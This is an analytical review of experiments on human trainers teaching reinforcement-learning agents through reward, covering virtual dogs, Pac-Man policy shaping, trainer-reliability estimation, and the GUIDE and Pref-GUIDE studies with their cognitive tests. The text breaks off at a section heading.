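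People in the same group disagreed widely, even though they had all seen the same dog do the same things. In the "bad" group, half gave 24 or more. The mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or less, which means some people punished a step that others praised. They may have disagreed partly because some compared the detour with what the dog used to do, while others compared it with the shortest route, which the instructions asked for.

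MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning program, COACH, on the idea that feedback measures how much better or worse a move is than what the agent currently tends to do. Suppose the routes are worth 0 (through the green), 6 (the detour) and 10 (the best route). The detour is then an improvement of about 6 for an agent that nearly always walks through the green, but a loss of about 4 for one that nearly always takes the best route. Once the agent always takes the best route, that route is no longer an improvement, so the trainer can stop giving feedback. COACH makes a move more likely after reward and less likely after punishment, in proportion to the feedback, and doesn't predict what feedback the trainer will give.

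TAMER predicts the trainer's reward, and this can backfire. In one demonstration, a researcher used many rapid rewards to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed still. The researcher then rewarded it once, and it drove forward. One press was less reward than TAMER predicted for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the one for moving. A trainer who gives less reward because the agent is doing well could cause the same reversal. The robot's only trainer was one of the researchers, so the demonstration shows how the reversal can happen but not how often lay trainers run into it.

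COACH's model also fits only some trainers. It predicts that trainers will gradually stop rewarding a task once the agent has mastered it, but 24 of Ho's 41 trainers showed no significant decline in reward over seven days of perfect performance.

### Do teachers adapt to the learner?

Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, recruited 791 people for a task in which a fixed approach works poorly. A dog starts on the rightmost of four tiles in a row, next to the door of its home, and the trainer has to teach it to go right from every tile. A dog that goes right immediately never sees the other tiles, so the trainer must first drive it left, by punishing a right move or rewarding a left one, and then undo that lesson. Each person trained three dogs, with up to 40 steps for each.

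The researchers proved that an ideal teacher who knows how the dog learns can teach all six kinds of dog equally fast, and they put the average at 11 steps. People did much worse, and their success depended on the kind of dog. The table averages over the two versions of the screen described below.

| Kind of learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 49% |
| γ = 0.1 | 47% |
| γ = 0.45 | 36% |
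| γ = 0.9 | 23% |
| Adds up all feedback on a move | 32% |
| Averages all feedback on a move | 27% |

The dogs in the four rows with a γ replace 90% of a move's old value after every response, so they forget quickly. The last two rows are versions of the learner that takes feedback as a message. They also ignore future reward, but they did worse than the dogs with a low γ because the trainer in this task must temporarily reward the wrong thing, and these learners take each reward to mean "this is correct." If the trainer punishes a right move with −1 and later rewards it with +1, the move's value goes from −0.9 to +0.81 for the γ = 0 dog, but only returns to zero for the dogs that add or average. So the advantage that Ho found for message-reading dogs doesn't carry over to every task.

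Chuang and colleagues say that people clearly adapted their teaching. They shuffled each person's feedback on a given move into a random order and gave it to 1,000 simulated dogs, none of which learned the task. So the order of the feedback mattered, but it must in any task that requires teaching a lesson and then reversing it. The result is not evidence that people adapted to their particular kind of dog. The fall from 49% to 23% suggests that people adapted too little, since a good enough teacher could have closed the gap.

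The success rates are probably all too low. The researchers excluded 203 dogs that had learned in fewer than 11 steps, because they attributed this to luck. But 11 steps is the ideal teacher's average, so the ideal teacher would sometimes need fewer too. Counting those dogs as successes would raise the overall rate from about 35% to about 41%.

All participants could see the dog's current preferences on screen. As they moved the slider, half could also see how each amount of feedback would change those preferences. This preview did not significantly affect the success rate, but successful trainers who had it needed about two fewer steps than those without it. The results section gives only group averages, so it is unclear whether the same people succeeded with all three of their dogs.

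### Judging what an agent has learned

A trainer who wants to adapt has to work out from the agent's behavior what it has learned. People seem to be good at judging how well an agent performs. Ho's 37 trainers rated their dog's ability after each day, and the ratings closely followed the probability that it would choose the right move (an average correlation of 0.93 per person). Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (*Can you see how I learn?*, 2025) had 34 people watch videos of two learning robots, one that cleaned a room and one that pushed a box of medicine across a table. The viewers' average estimates of progress stayed close to the robots' actual progress. In both studies the agents mostly got better over time, so someone who just expected improvement would also have scored well.

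People are worse at judging how an agent learns. Hilpert and colleagues asked viewers to describe the robots' goals, knowledge, decisions and learning. In 90 remarks, viewers said a robot chose its actions by their expected outcomes, such as by calculating the right path to the dirt. In 49, they said it acted at random or by trial and error. In an earlier set of nine interviews, one viewer thought an agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety. The researchers suggest such misreadings may lead teachers to create reward loops, but the study could not test this because its viewers only watched.

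Ho's scripted dog ignored its trainers completely. Afterwards, Ho asked them to rate how responsive it had been to their feedback, from 1 (not responsive at all) to 5. The average rating was 3.45, and none of the 37 trainers chose 1.

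## Pac-Man teachers, instructions about silence, and estimated reliability

The program that learned from the virtual dogs' trainers had to infer what each person's silence meant. Researchers can also tell people beforehand what silence will mean, which might make trainers more alike. Or they can let trainers differ and have the program weight each person's feedback by its estimated reliability. Knox and Stone gave all their Tetris trainers the same strategy hints in 2009, so their study can't show whether advice helps.

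In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues used a small version of Pac-Man to compare different instructions about silence.

### Twenty-six people judge the same games

Pac-Man eats food pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. He earns 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 500 for getting caught and 1 for each time step. The 26 volunteers, recruited on a university campus, played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video. They then judged two more five-minute videos, recorded on mazes called boards 2 and 3. Pac-Man paused after every move to give people time to press "c" for a correct action or "b" for a bad one. These first instructions did not specify what silence (pressing neither key) meant.

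The researchers had played the recorded games, and no agent learned while people watched, so this was not live reward. Teachers couldn't see the effect of a press or change their approach as the agent improved. But all 26 judged the same moves, so their feedback was easier to compare than that of the Tetris trainers, who each saw different boards.

The researchers then told the volunteers that the study was really about silence and gave each half of them different instructions.

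| | "Silence means no mistake" (13 people) | "Silence means it could have done better" (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Press "b" | Whenever Pac-Man could have done better | Only when sure of a serious mistake |
| Press "c" | Only when sure the move was the best one | When the move was reasonably good |
| Stay silent | When the move was reasonably good | When the move was not very good |

Everyone judged the same two videos again, mirrored left to right so that people would not recognise them. Cederborg and colleagues assigned each new teacher to whichever group kept the two groups most alike in Pac-Man skill, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback. With only 26 people, this probably balanced those three things better than random assignment would have.

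### From key presses to a probability

The researchers gave the judgements to an agent that also learned from the game's score by Q-learning, which estimates how many points each move will eventually bring. They combined the two sources of learning by policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues had introduced in 2013 and tested only with a simulated teacher. Policy shaping treats each press as evidence about whether a move was right. The strength of that evidence depends on the teacher's consistency, C, the probability that a reward or punishment correctly labels the action it refers to. C is 1 for a teacher who never makes a mistake and 0.5 for one whose feedback is no better than chance.

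Let Δ be the number of rewards minus the number of punishments that a teacher has given one move in one situation. The probability that the move is good is then

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With no feedback, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. The table shows what happens after one, three or minus three net rewards.

| Teacher's C | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
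| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Three rewards for a move mean it is almost certainly good if the teacher is right 90% of the time, but almost certainly bad if the teacher is right only 30% of the time. C equals 1 − ε, where ε is the error rate in the model of the virtual dogs' trainers, and the two programs weigh rewards and punishments in the same way.

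The formula assumes that a teacher's mistakes are independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this is an approximation, because someone who misjudges a move once is more likely to misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher with C = 0.6 rewards a move three times because of one fixed belief about it. The second and third rewards add no information, so the probability should be 0.6, but the formula gives 0.77.

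To choose a move, the agent multiplies this probability by the one it has learned from the game's score, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For example, an agent that has learned nothing from the score gives each of four moves a probability of 0.25. If a teacher with C = 0.7 has given "left" three net rewards and has not judged the other moves, the agent goes left 38% of the time, since 0.93 / (0.93 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.38. Three net punishments would reduce that to about 5%. In this version of the formula, approval alone can never raise an untrained agent's 25% above 40%, while punishment can bring it close to zero.

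Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7 for all 26 teachers instead of measuring it for each one. Three net rewards for an action therefore always gave an estimated 0.93 probability that the action was optimal, regardless of who the teacher was. The experiment tested whether policy shaping works with real people, but not whether it can correct for differences between them.

### People compared with a simulated teacher

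The researchers trained agents for 1,000 games on each teacher's feedback and repeated this 30 times per teacher. Q-learning eventually masters these boards without help, so they measured the average score over all 1,000 games, which is higher when the agent learns faster. They also built a simulated teacher from one policy that always wins. It approved moves that matched this policy, punished moves that differed, and stayed silent in situations it had not met while learning. The table gives mean scores, with the standard deviation between learning runs in parentheses.

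| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 (11.7) | 354 (36.6) |
| Simulated teacher | 444 (10.1) | 372 (27.2) |
| People, meaning of silence left open | 462 (15.4) | 413 (56.9) |
| People told that silence means no mistake | 447 (17.7) | 371 (53.6) |
| People told that silence means it could have done better | 459 (17.8) | 410 (56.0) |

With the open instructions, people's feedback was more useful than the simulated teacher's on both boards. The simulated teacher was not very hard to beat, because it punished good moves that were not part of its own way of winning, whereas people could approve of several ways. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 780 learning runs were independent, although only 26 people supplied the feedback. Allowing for this widens the margins on the two boards from about 1 and 4 points to roughly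 5 and 20, but people's leads of 18 and 41 points still hold.

The standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how much the teachers differed, although they include the luck of each learning run. All the runs with the simulated teacher used the same feedback, so their standard deviations, 10 points on board 2 and 27 on board 3, reflect luck alone. If luck mattered as much in the runs with human feedback, subtracting its variance from the total leaves a standard deviation between teachers of about 12 points on board 2 (√(15.4² − 10.1²)) and 50 on board 3.

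On board 2, agents with a teacher scored an average of 36 points more than agents without one, and nearly every teacher helped. On board 3, the average gain was 59 points, not much more than the standard deviation between teachers. If the teachers' scores followed a bell curve, roughly one in ten would have left the agent worse off than having no teacher. This estimate is uncertain because learning from human feedback may itself be more erratic than learning without it. On board 3, agents sometimes learned late that grabbing the central pellet too early could trap them. With 30 runs per teacher, the researchers could have measured the spread between teachers directly, but they published only the pooled figures.

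### What the instructions changed

Neither instruction about silence improved on the open one. People told that silence would mean the move could have been better did about as well as those given the open instruction. Telling people that silence meant no mistake reduced the gain from 36 points to 21 on board 2 and from 59 to 17 on board 3. The comparison between the two groups of 13 is weaker than it looks, for the same reason as before. Accounting for the spread between teachers, the difference has a p value of about 0.05 on each board, and the two results are not independent because the same people produced both.

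Everyone judged the videos with the open instructions first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later scores, but that would not explain why one group did worse than the other. A likelier cause is that the two sets of instructions also changed when people should punish. Someone told to press "b" whenever Pac-Man could have done better will punish decent moves that were only second best, and punishment has a strong effect in policy shaping. Cederborg and colleagues also suggest that people naturally mean silence as approval, and that trying to give it a particular meaning makes the results worse.

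The instructions did not make teachers in this experiment more alike. On board 2, the standard deviation rose slightly under both instructions, and on board 3 it barely changed. The instructions either lowered the average or left it unchanged.

People were silent after about 30% of moves. With feedback from the open instructions, agents on both boards learned faster when the researchers counted each silence as approval. Counting silence as approval worked better even for people who had been told that silence would mean disapproval.

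The recorded games explain part of this result. The researchers also trained agents on invented feedback, and agents whose feedback approved every move in the videos did significantly better than agents whose feedback condemned every move. The people in the videos sometimes won, while an agent moving at random almost always dies, so the recorded moves were better than random ones on the whole, though some were bad. An agent that is still learning makes many more bad moves, so counting silence as approval would be riskier. The virtual dogs' reward-focused trainers, for example, were silent mostly after mistakes.

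### Estimating each trainer's C

Setting C to one value for everyone is a problem if trainers differ in accuracy. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended policy shaping to estimate C for each trainer while the agent learns. For every move that a trainer has judged, the program does the following:

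1. It starts with C = 0.5.
2. It combines the trainer's feedback with what the agent has learned from the game's score to calculate P, the probability that the move is the best one in that situation.
3. It sets C to (P × rewards + (1 − P) × punishments) / (rewards + punishments).
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the new C.

Suppose a trainer has rewarded a move three times and punished it once. If P settles at 0.9, the trainer's estimated reliability is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70, which is fairly high. If P settles at 0.1, the same feedback gives an estimate of 0.30, which is worse than chance.

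The program then averages these estimates into one C per trainer. It gives more weight to situations in which the trainer has responded often and to those in which the agent's estimates of future points are far from zero. Those estimates of future points all start at zero, so situations the agent has learned nothing about hardly count. Older evidence loses 2% of its weight with each update, so C can adjust if the trainer changes.

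The method needs a source of information other than the trainer, in this case the game's score. Without one, a program with a single trainer can't tell a person who rewards good moves from one who rewards bad moves, because the key presses may be identical. A TAMER agent doesn't receive the score, so it couldn't use this method unchanged. A researcher could instead check the trainer's feedback on moves whose right answer is known in advance. With 100 such judgements, an estimated C of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.79.

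Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid, with eight trainers whose true C ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer responded to a fifth of the moves. The estimates of C all converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than both an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer and an agent with no trainers. In tests with one trainer at a time, assuming C = 0.8 severely harmed learning when the true value was different.

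All of these trainers were simulated. Each was wrong at the same rate in every situation, which is the pattern of mistakes the program assumes. A person is more likely to be wrong in complicated positions than in simple ones. Yamagata and colleagues propose estimating C separately for groups of situations, but they had not done so.

Their formula also assumes that each situation has only one best move, so rewarding "left" counts against the other three directions. In the earlier example with C = 0.7, three net rewards for "left" would raise its probability to 81%, compared with 38% without this assumption. The agent learns faster if the assumption is right. But the people who taught Pac-Man were useful partly because they approved of several ways to win. This program would count some of that approval as error and could underestimate the C of a good teacher.

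In the simulations, estimating C both improved learning on average and narrowed the spread. A trainer with C = 0.2 became about as useful as one with 0.8, because the program learned to reverse that trainer's feedback. But a trainer with C = 0.5 still contributes nothing, because random presses carry no information. Few people are likely to be wrong 80% of the time unless they have mixed up the keys. The volunteers who taught the virtual dog had an estimated average C of about 0.92. Estimating C would probably help most on harder tasks, where people's accuracy ranges from little better than chance to nearly perfect. There it would limit the damage from poor trainers without making them as useful as good ones.

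### A dog that slows down when it is unsure

A trainer's accuracy may also depend on how much time the agent allows for each judgement. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) varied the speed of a virtual dog that learned commands like those in the group's 2015 study, again from reward and punishment. The dog took 0.5 to 2 seconds per step and moved more slowly when it was less certain which move was best.

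The program measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one move is certainly right and grows as the probability spreads over several moves. The time per step is

T = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−10(H − 0.5))),

where H is the entropy. A dog that is certain of its next move takes about 0.5 seconds. If it gives one move a probability of 90% and another 10%, H is 0.33 and the step takes 0.7 seconds. With two equally likely moves, H is 0.69 and the step takes 1.8 seconds.

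The 60 participants were paid online workers who had passed a test of the controls. Each trained two dogs on the same three tasks, under two conditions that the researchers picked at random from four: always fast, always slow, adaptive, or adaptive with an explanation of why the speed changed. The adaptive dog needed significantly less time than the slow dog and significantly fewer steps than the fast one. The share of tasks taught successfully did not differ significantly among the fast, slow and adaptive dogs.

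A dog with a fixed, intermediate speed might also have taken less time than the slow dog and fewer steps than the fast one. Peng and colleagues tried fixed speeds of 0.75 and 1 second per step in a pilot but left them out of the main experiment, so it is unclear how much the dog gained by adapting its speed. They report that people responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's slow steps than of its fast ones. That could help the dog where it most needs feedback, but the reason may just be that people had more time to press a key.

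Explaining the changes in speed led people to give more feedback (p < 0.05) but did not noticeably improve the training. Of the people who had a preference, 73% chose the constant-speed dog over the adaptive one because they found it easier to predict or control.

Adapting the speed made the average session more efficient but didn't help more people succeed. Peng and colleagues give no figures on how much individual trainers differed, so their experiment can't show whether adapting the speed helps weak trainers more than strong ones.

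Slowing down every action doesn't always help. In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (2021), Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had people new to machine learning guide an agent through a maze with the arrow keys, telling it what to do rather than judging what it had done. In a safe maze, an agent that waited two seconds before following each instruction did about as well as one that responded at once. The delayed agent did worse when the maze contained water that ended the attempt.

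### Coaching the trainer

The instructions about silence told people what their keys would mean, but little about how to teach. *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports four web experiments that gave people a teaching strategy designed for the program they were teaching. The program learned from labelled examples, not from live reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward trainers.

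In the first experiment, 160 people taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, from up to 16 features. Half were given a step-by-step strategy. They were to show one angry face, then another that differed in every irrelevant feature, which proves in one step that none of those features matter. Then they were to show non-angry faces that each differed from an angry one in just one important feature. An angry face has two important features, so four examples are enough. The other half got no strategy but could win extra pay for training the best robot with the fewest examples.

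After the minimum number of examples that could have been enough, the program's average accuracy was 0.82 when people were coached in the strategy and 0.39 when they weren't (p < 0.001). The standard deviations were 0.31 and 0.32, so coaching did not narrow the spread. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so an average of 0.82 with such a large standard deviation means that many people did almost perfectly while some were far behind.

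Much of the remaining spread probably arose because people did not follow the strategy correctly. Only 17 of the 80 coached people followed it perfectly, although 57 said they had no problems, so at least 40 made mistakes without noticing. The hardest part was changing one feature at a time, because people had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest a screen that stores earlier examples, or a learner that asks about those features itself.

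Simpler advice, to choose examples close to the border between the two categories, also helped, though less than the full strategy in the face task. When people taught a program to tell polar bears from other animals, this advice gave an advantage after five examples (p = 0.046), but the advantage had disappeared by the end because nearly everyone's program was almost perfect. The spread in that task also narrowed without coaching as people gave more examples.

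Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, coached people in giving reward. They randomly assigned 20 novices to guided and unguided groups of ten. Participants saw eight pictures of a robot arm's position and its next move, and rated each on a slider. The reward was not live, because the robot learned from the ratings afterwards. During practice, the guided group saw a second bar with the ideal rating.

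In the practice task, the arm has to reach a point, and the ideal rating for each move is minus 0.01 times the square of the distance to the target in millimetres, minus 0.01 times the square of the length of the move. An arm 50 mm from the target gets −25 for staying still and −50 for going straight there. These ratings suit a robot that adds up future reward, since it loses another 25 points at every later step if it stays still. But someone who treats reward as a message would rate the direct move higher. The practice therefore taught people to give reward as an incentive, which most of the people who trained the dogs in the garden did not do.

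After practice, the guided group's ratings were 83% closer to the ideal in the practised task, and the robot's path was 89% closer (p = 0.013). The unguided group did not improve significantly. In a new task, where the arm had to reach a line, the guided group's ratings were 64% closer to the ideal. The robot's path also improved by 70%, but this was not significant (p = 0.27), although the abstract presents it as a finding. The penalty for long moves is the same in both tasks, so people could carry over part of the formula without becoming better teachers in general.

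Sun and colleagues report p values as low as 10⁻¹³ for the ratings, but a Wilcoxon test on ten people cannot give one below about 0.002. They probably counted all 80 ratings as independent. They also tested each group for improvement separately, and a significant change in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The coaching very likely improved the average rating, but they give no figures on whether the ten guided people became more alike.

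Other recent work coaches people who teach by demonstration or example. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024), an earlier experiment from the same group, randomly assigned novices to practise demonstrating a movement with or without guidance. Sun and colleagues reported a 79% gain in the robot's accuracy. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) had 150 people in three groups teach a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. Before each lesson, people typed what they meant to teach. A language model matched this to a list of concepts, and the program compared those with what the robot had learned. Someone who meant to teach "different shapes and colors" but showed two circles and a square in three colours would be told that the robot had learned only the colours.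 This feedback led to better teaching than information about the robot's performance or no feedback. A Tetris trainer with a graph of cleared lines gets only performance information, and can see that the agent is failing but not which lesson it has misunderstood.

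## Fifty trainers who also took cognitive tests

Coaching can change what people believe about teaching, but trainers may also differ in abilities that a few minutes of advice won't alter, such as reaction speed. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, gave 50 adults six short cognitive tests and then had them train agents in three computer games. They report that people who scored higher on the tests trained better agents. If so, researchers could use the tests to predict who will train well, which they could not do with the questionnaires on empathy and competitiveness.

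The participants received $20 each and had no prior knowledge of the games or the learning program. Zhang and colleagues call their sample the largest among related studies, but the samples of 79 Tetris students and 561 museum visitors were larger. Theirs is still much larger than the group of nine people who taught *Deep TAMER* to bowl, and the agents in all three games learned from images.

### Rating with the mouse

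A game of Bowling has ten rolls, and the agent decides where to release the ball, when to steer it and in which direction. In Find Treasure, the agent searches a maze it can only partly see. In Hide-and-Seek, it chases another character, which follows fixed rules, through a similar maze. An attempt at either maze game lasts at most 15 seconds.

Trainers rated the agent by holding the mouse over a window on the screen instead of pressing keys. The mouse's position gave each of the agent's decisions a rating between −1 and 1. The agent made about two decisions a second, so ten minutes of training produced about 1,200 ratings, while a Tetris student judged about 800 placements. Constant ratings remove the problem of trainers giving no feedback, but a trainer who looks away with the mouse still on the window keeps giving ratings.

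The learner was DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), a standard program that estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. Unlike TAMER, it learned from the sum of the game's own reward and the trainer's rating. In the maze games, the agent loses 1 point per decision and gains 10 for reaching the treasure or catching the other character. If the trainer rates a step at 0.6, the agent's total reward for that step is −0.4.

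This sum protects the agent from the reward loops that Ho's trainers created for their dogs. Since a rating can't exceed 1, a step that does not reach the target is never worth more than zero, so the agent has an incentive to finish even if its trainer approves of everything. The game in effect punishes dawdling, which many of the dog trainers did not do.

After ten minutes, the trainer stopped. A neural network that had been learning to predict the trainer's ratings then supplied ratings for another ten minutes.

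### What the ratings added

Zhang and colleagues compared these agents with DDPG and another standard learner, SAC, both trained only on the game's reward, and with an extended version of Deep TAMER trained only on people's feedback. In the maze games, they also trained another DDPG agent on a detailed reward written by programmers, first for exploring and then, once the target was in view, for getting closer to it. They treated this agent as an upper limit.

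In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the maze games, the agents with human ratings had a success rate up to 30 percent higher than DDPG alone and up to 50 percent higher than Deep TAMER. The researchers don't specify whether these are percentages or percentage points, or whether they apply to all 50 trainers. For all 50, they report a lead over Deep TAMER of up to 40 points and a "large margin" over the learners trained without people. The agents of the 15 people with the best test scores did better than the average and came closer to the upper limit. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no table of scores.

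People's ratings seem to have helped partly by making the agents explore. In Find Treasure, after two minutes of feedback, agents trained by the 15 best scorers uncovered the maze faster than DDPG alone. DDPG had caught up by the end of training.

The researchers also plotted the share of trainers whose agents reached each score, which most earlier studies did not do. In both maze games, more trainers reached a given score with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. But the game's reward could account for much of the difference, because GUIDE's agent can learn from it even if the trainer's ratings are useless, while a Deep TAMER agent depends entirely on its trainer. Plotting runs of DDPG, which has no trainer, on the same graph would have shown how many trainers helped their agent and how many made it worse.

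### Six short tests

In *CREW*, a closely related study from the same laboratory, Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) had 50 people take the same tests and train Deep TAMER agents in the same three games by clicking a positive or a negative button. Neither paper states whether the same people took part in both studies. If they did, the agreement between the studies is weaker evidence, because anything unusual about the people or their test scores would affect both.

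Each test had six trials. *GUIDE* shows the correlation of each test with each game only as shaded squares and small plots, while *CREW* names the significant correlations in its text. The table uses the ones *CREW* names. "Total" means the sum of a person's three game scores.

| Test | What people did | Significant link with the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Line up a ball with a target across the screen in five seconds | None |
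| Reflex | Click as soon as the screen turned from yellow to green | Hide-and-Seek |
| Theory of behavior | Watch a ball move for five seconds, then click where it would be a second later | Find Treasure |
| Mental rotation | Find the one shape of three that can't be rotated to match another | Find Treasure, total |
| Mental fitting | Find the one piece of three that fits another | Find Treasure, total |
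| Spatial mapping | Watch a video of an agent in a maze, then pick out that maze from three | Not analyzed |

None of the test scores were significantly linked to Bowling performance. In *GUIDE*, mental rotation and mental fitting were also the best predictors of overall success, and people with faster reflexes again trained better Hide-and-Seek agents.

The link between reflexes and Hide-and-Seek is less certain than the table suggests. *CREW* describes it as significant in the text, but a figure caption lists Find Treasure as the only game with significant correlations.

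The missing spatial test is also a loss because it is the one most like the maze games. Zhang and colleagues first removed outliers, scores far outside the middle half of the group, and then dropped the test because everyone left had done equally well. That result follows almost automatically from the outlier rule. Suppose 40 of the 50 people get all six mazes right. The middle half then all have the same score, so the range of normal scores shrinks to a single value and the rule removes the other ten people. The people removed from the study may have been those whose difficulty with mazes mattered most.

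### How strong the link is

Zhang and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 7.522 (p = 0.001) between people's rank on the tests and their agents' performance, but a Pearson correlation can't exceed 1. A misplaced decimal point wouldn't explain this, since a correlation of 0.75 among 50 people would have a p value far below 0.001. The number may be the slope of a regression line, which can take any value.

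If the p value is right and the analysis included all 50 people, the correlation was about 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.20 to 0.65. Test scores would then account for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance. The relationship is real, but test scores are a poor way to choose trainers. If both measures followed a bell curve, the 15 people with the highest scores would train agents that averaged about half a standard deviation above the mean, and four or five of them would still train a below-average agent.

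The number of correlations is a smaller problem here than it was for personality. With five tests and three games, the *CREW* analysis has 15 basic correlations, and fewer than one should be significant by chance. *CREW* reports four in its text. If the correlations were independent, four or more would be significant by chance less than once in a hundred times. They aren't independent, because three of the four involve the same Find Treasure scores, and mental rotation and mental fitting are very similar tasks. The safest reading is that people who are good at spatial puzzles trained better agents in Find Treasure, and that a second finding, about reflexes, is doubtful. The correlations with the total add little, because the researchers think Find Treasure is largely responsible for them.

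Both measures were also noisy, so the true correlation could be stronger than 0.45. Someone who can solve 70% of the rotation puzzles would typically score within about 19 percentage points of that on six of them. In Bowling, the researchers tested each saved agent on a single game of ten rolls, compared with 100 attempts in the maze games, so they could easily have missed a correlation there.

Choosing the top 15 affects how the graph looks more than it affects the conclusion. Neither paper gives a reason for 15, and the comparison group of all 50 includes them. If the top 15 average 7 points more than all 50, they average 10 points more than the other 35. *CREW* also plots the top 25 against the bottom 25, which includes everyone without overlap.

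### What the tests may be measuring

Every test used a mouse or a timer or both, and so did the training. People who often play video games would probably click faster, read a partly hidden maze more easily and recognize good play. The papers report no measure of gaming experience, although the welcome message in *CREW* mentions tests of "gaming proficiency". They don't report people's ages either, and older people tend to react more slowly. Effort could also link test scores to training results. Someone who is tired, or there only for the $20, will do worse on ten minutes of tests and then pay less attention to the agents. *CREW* ended with a short survey but reports no results from it.

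The researchers suggest that in a fast game, people with quicker reactions match their ratings to the right decisions more accurately. But the agent makes a decision every half second, and adults' reaction times to a colour change usually differ by only about a tenth of a second. A difference that small would rarely move a rating to the wrong decision, so reaction time may instead be a proxy for age, alertness or experience with games.

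*GUIDE* could have tested this by shifting each participant's ratings by a personal delay, based on the reaction time the researchers had measured before training, and checking whether the link with reflexes disappeared. Instead, it assumed the same delay for everyone in a given game, two seconds in Bowling and one second in the maze games. The researchers had chosen these delays by trying the games themselves.

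Each person trained one agent per game with each method, so the results again mix skill with luck in a single session. Everyone trained in three games, but neither paper reports whether the people who did well in one also did well in the others. If they did, that would be evidence of a general ability to train agents, whatever the cognitive tests measure.

The claim has become firmer with each paper. *CREW* does "not draw a general conclusion from these early explorations". *GUIDE* reports strong individual differences and a significant correlation. A year later, two of the same researchers treated it as established that the top 15 give better guidance, although they had collected no new data on the question.

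### Turning ratings into comparisons

That later paper, *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025), aims to make agents depend less on who trains them. It reused the recorded ratings from *GUIDE* and changed only what happened after the trainers left. The agents got 15 more minutes of training in Bowling and 50 in the maze games. *Pref-GUIDE* lists five minutes of human feedback for Bowling, while *GUIDE* lists ten.

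Ji and Chen suspected that trainers' standards shift, so that a trainer who first approves of wandering around a maze later expects the agent to go straight to the treasure. A network that learns to predict the ratings then has to fit two different scores for the same behavior. The new method uses only the order of ratings given close together:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs.
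2. In each pair, it records a preference for the moment with the higher rating.
3. If the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the rating range, it records a tie.
4. It moves on by one rating and repeats.

Suppose a trainer who uses the whole range from −1 to 1 rates three moments in the same five seconds 0.60, 0.55 and 0.20. The first two count as a tie, and both rank above the third. Ten minutes of ratings yield about 10,800 different pairs.

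The program then learns a reward r for each moment such that the probability of preferring A to B is

e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A's reward is one unit higher than B's, the program predicts a preference for A 73% of the time. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so a trainer who rates everything 0.3 lower in the last five minutes still teaches the program almost the same thing. The drawback is that the program never directly compares a good stretch of play with a bad one a minute earlier.

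As evidence that standards shift, the researchers show that very similar moments, at least 100 decisions apart, often got very different ratings. Careless rating could produce the same pattern, and so could sensible rating that depends on context, since walking down a corridor is useful the first time and pointless the third. A steady fall in the ratings for the same behavior would have been better evidence. When Ji and Chen compared moments from the whole session instead of from five seconds, the agents did worse. This supports the method but doesn't show why it works, and they ran the test only on the top 15 trainers' data.

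With the top 15 trainers, agents trained on comparisons did better than *GUIDE*'s in all three games, but with all 50 they did slightly worse in Find Treasure. The other 35 trainers' agents must therefore have done worse than *GUIDE*'s on average in that game, so training on comparisons widened the gap between the best scorers and everyone else.

### Fifty models vote

The second version of the method combines the trainers' feedback. Ji and Chen trained a separate reward model on each person's comparisons, then used all 50 models to label pairs of moments from everyone's sessions. If 35 models score moment A higher than moment B, the label for that pair is about 0.7 in A's favor. A new reward model learns from these labels and guides the agents from then on.

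Voting works because independent mistakes cancel out. If each model picks the better of two moments only 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of 50 models will be right about 92% of the time. But voting doesn't correct mistakes that most trainers share. If nearly all trainers dislike backtracking, even when it is the quickest way out of a dead end, the majority vote will go against it too.

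Agents trained this way did best in every game, both for the top 15 trainers and for all 50. In both maze games, they even beat the agent trained with the programmers' detailed reward. A larger share of trainers also produced agents that reached each score. Ji and Chen report these results as curves, so the exact size of the gains isn't available.

They also tried two simpler ways of pooling. Training one model on all 50 people's comparisons worked better than voting in Bowling but worse in the maze games, where people's feedback conflicted more. Treating the majority's choice as certain, however close the vote was, did worse than using the graded labels.

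### Whether pooling helps weak trainers

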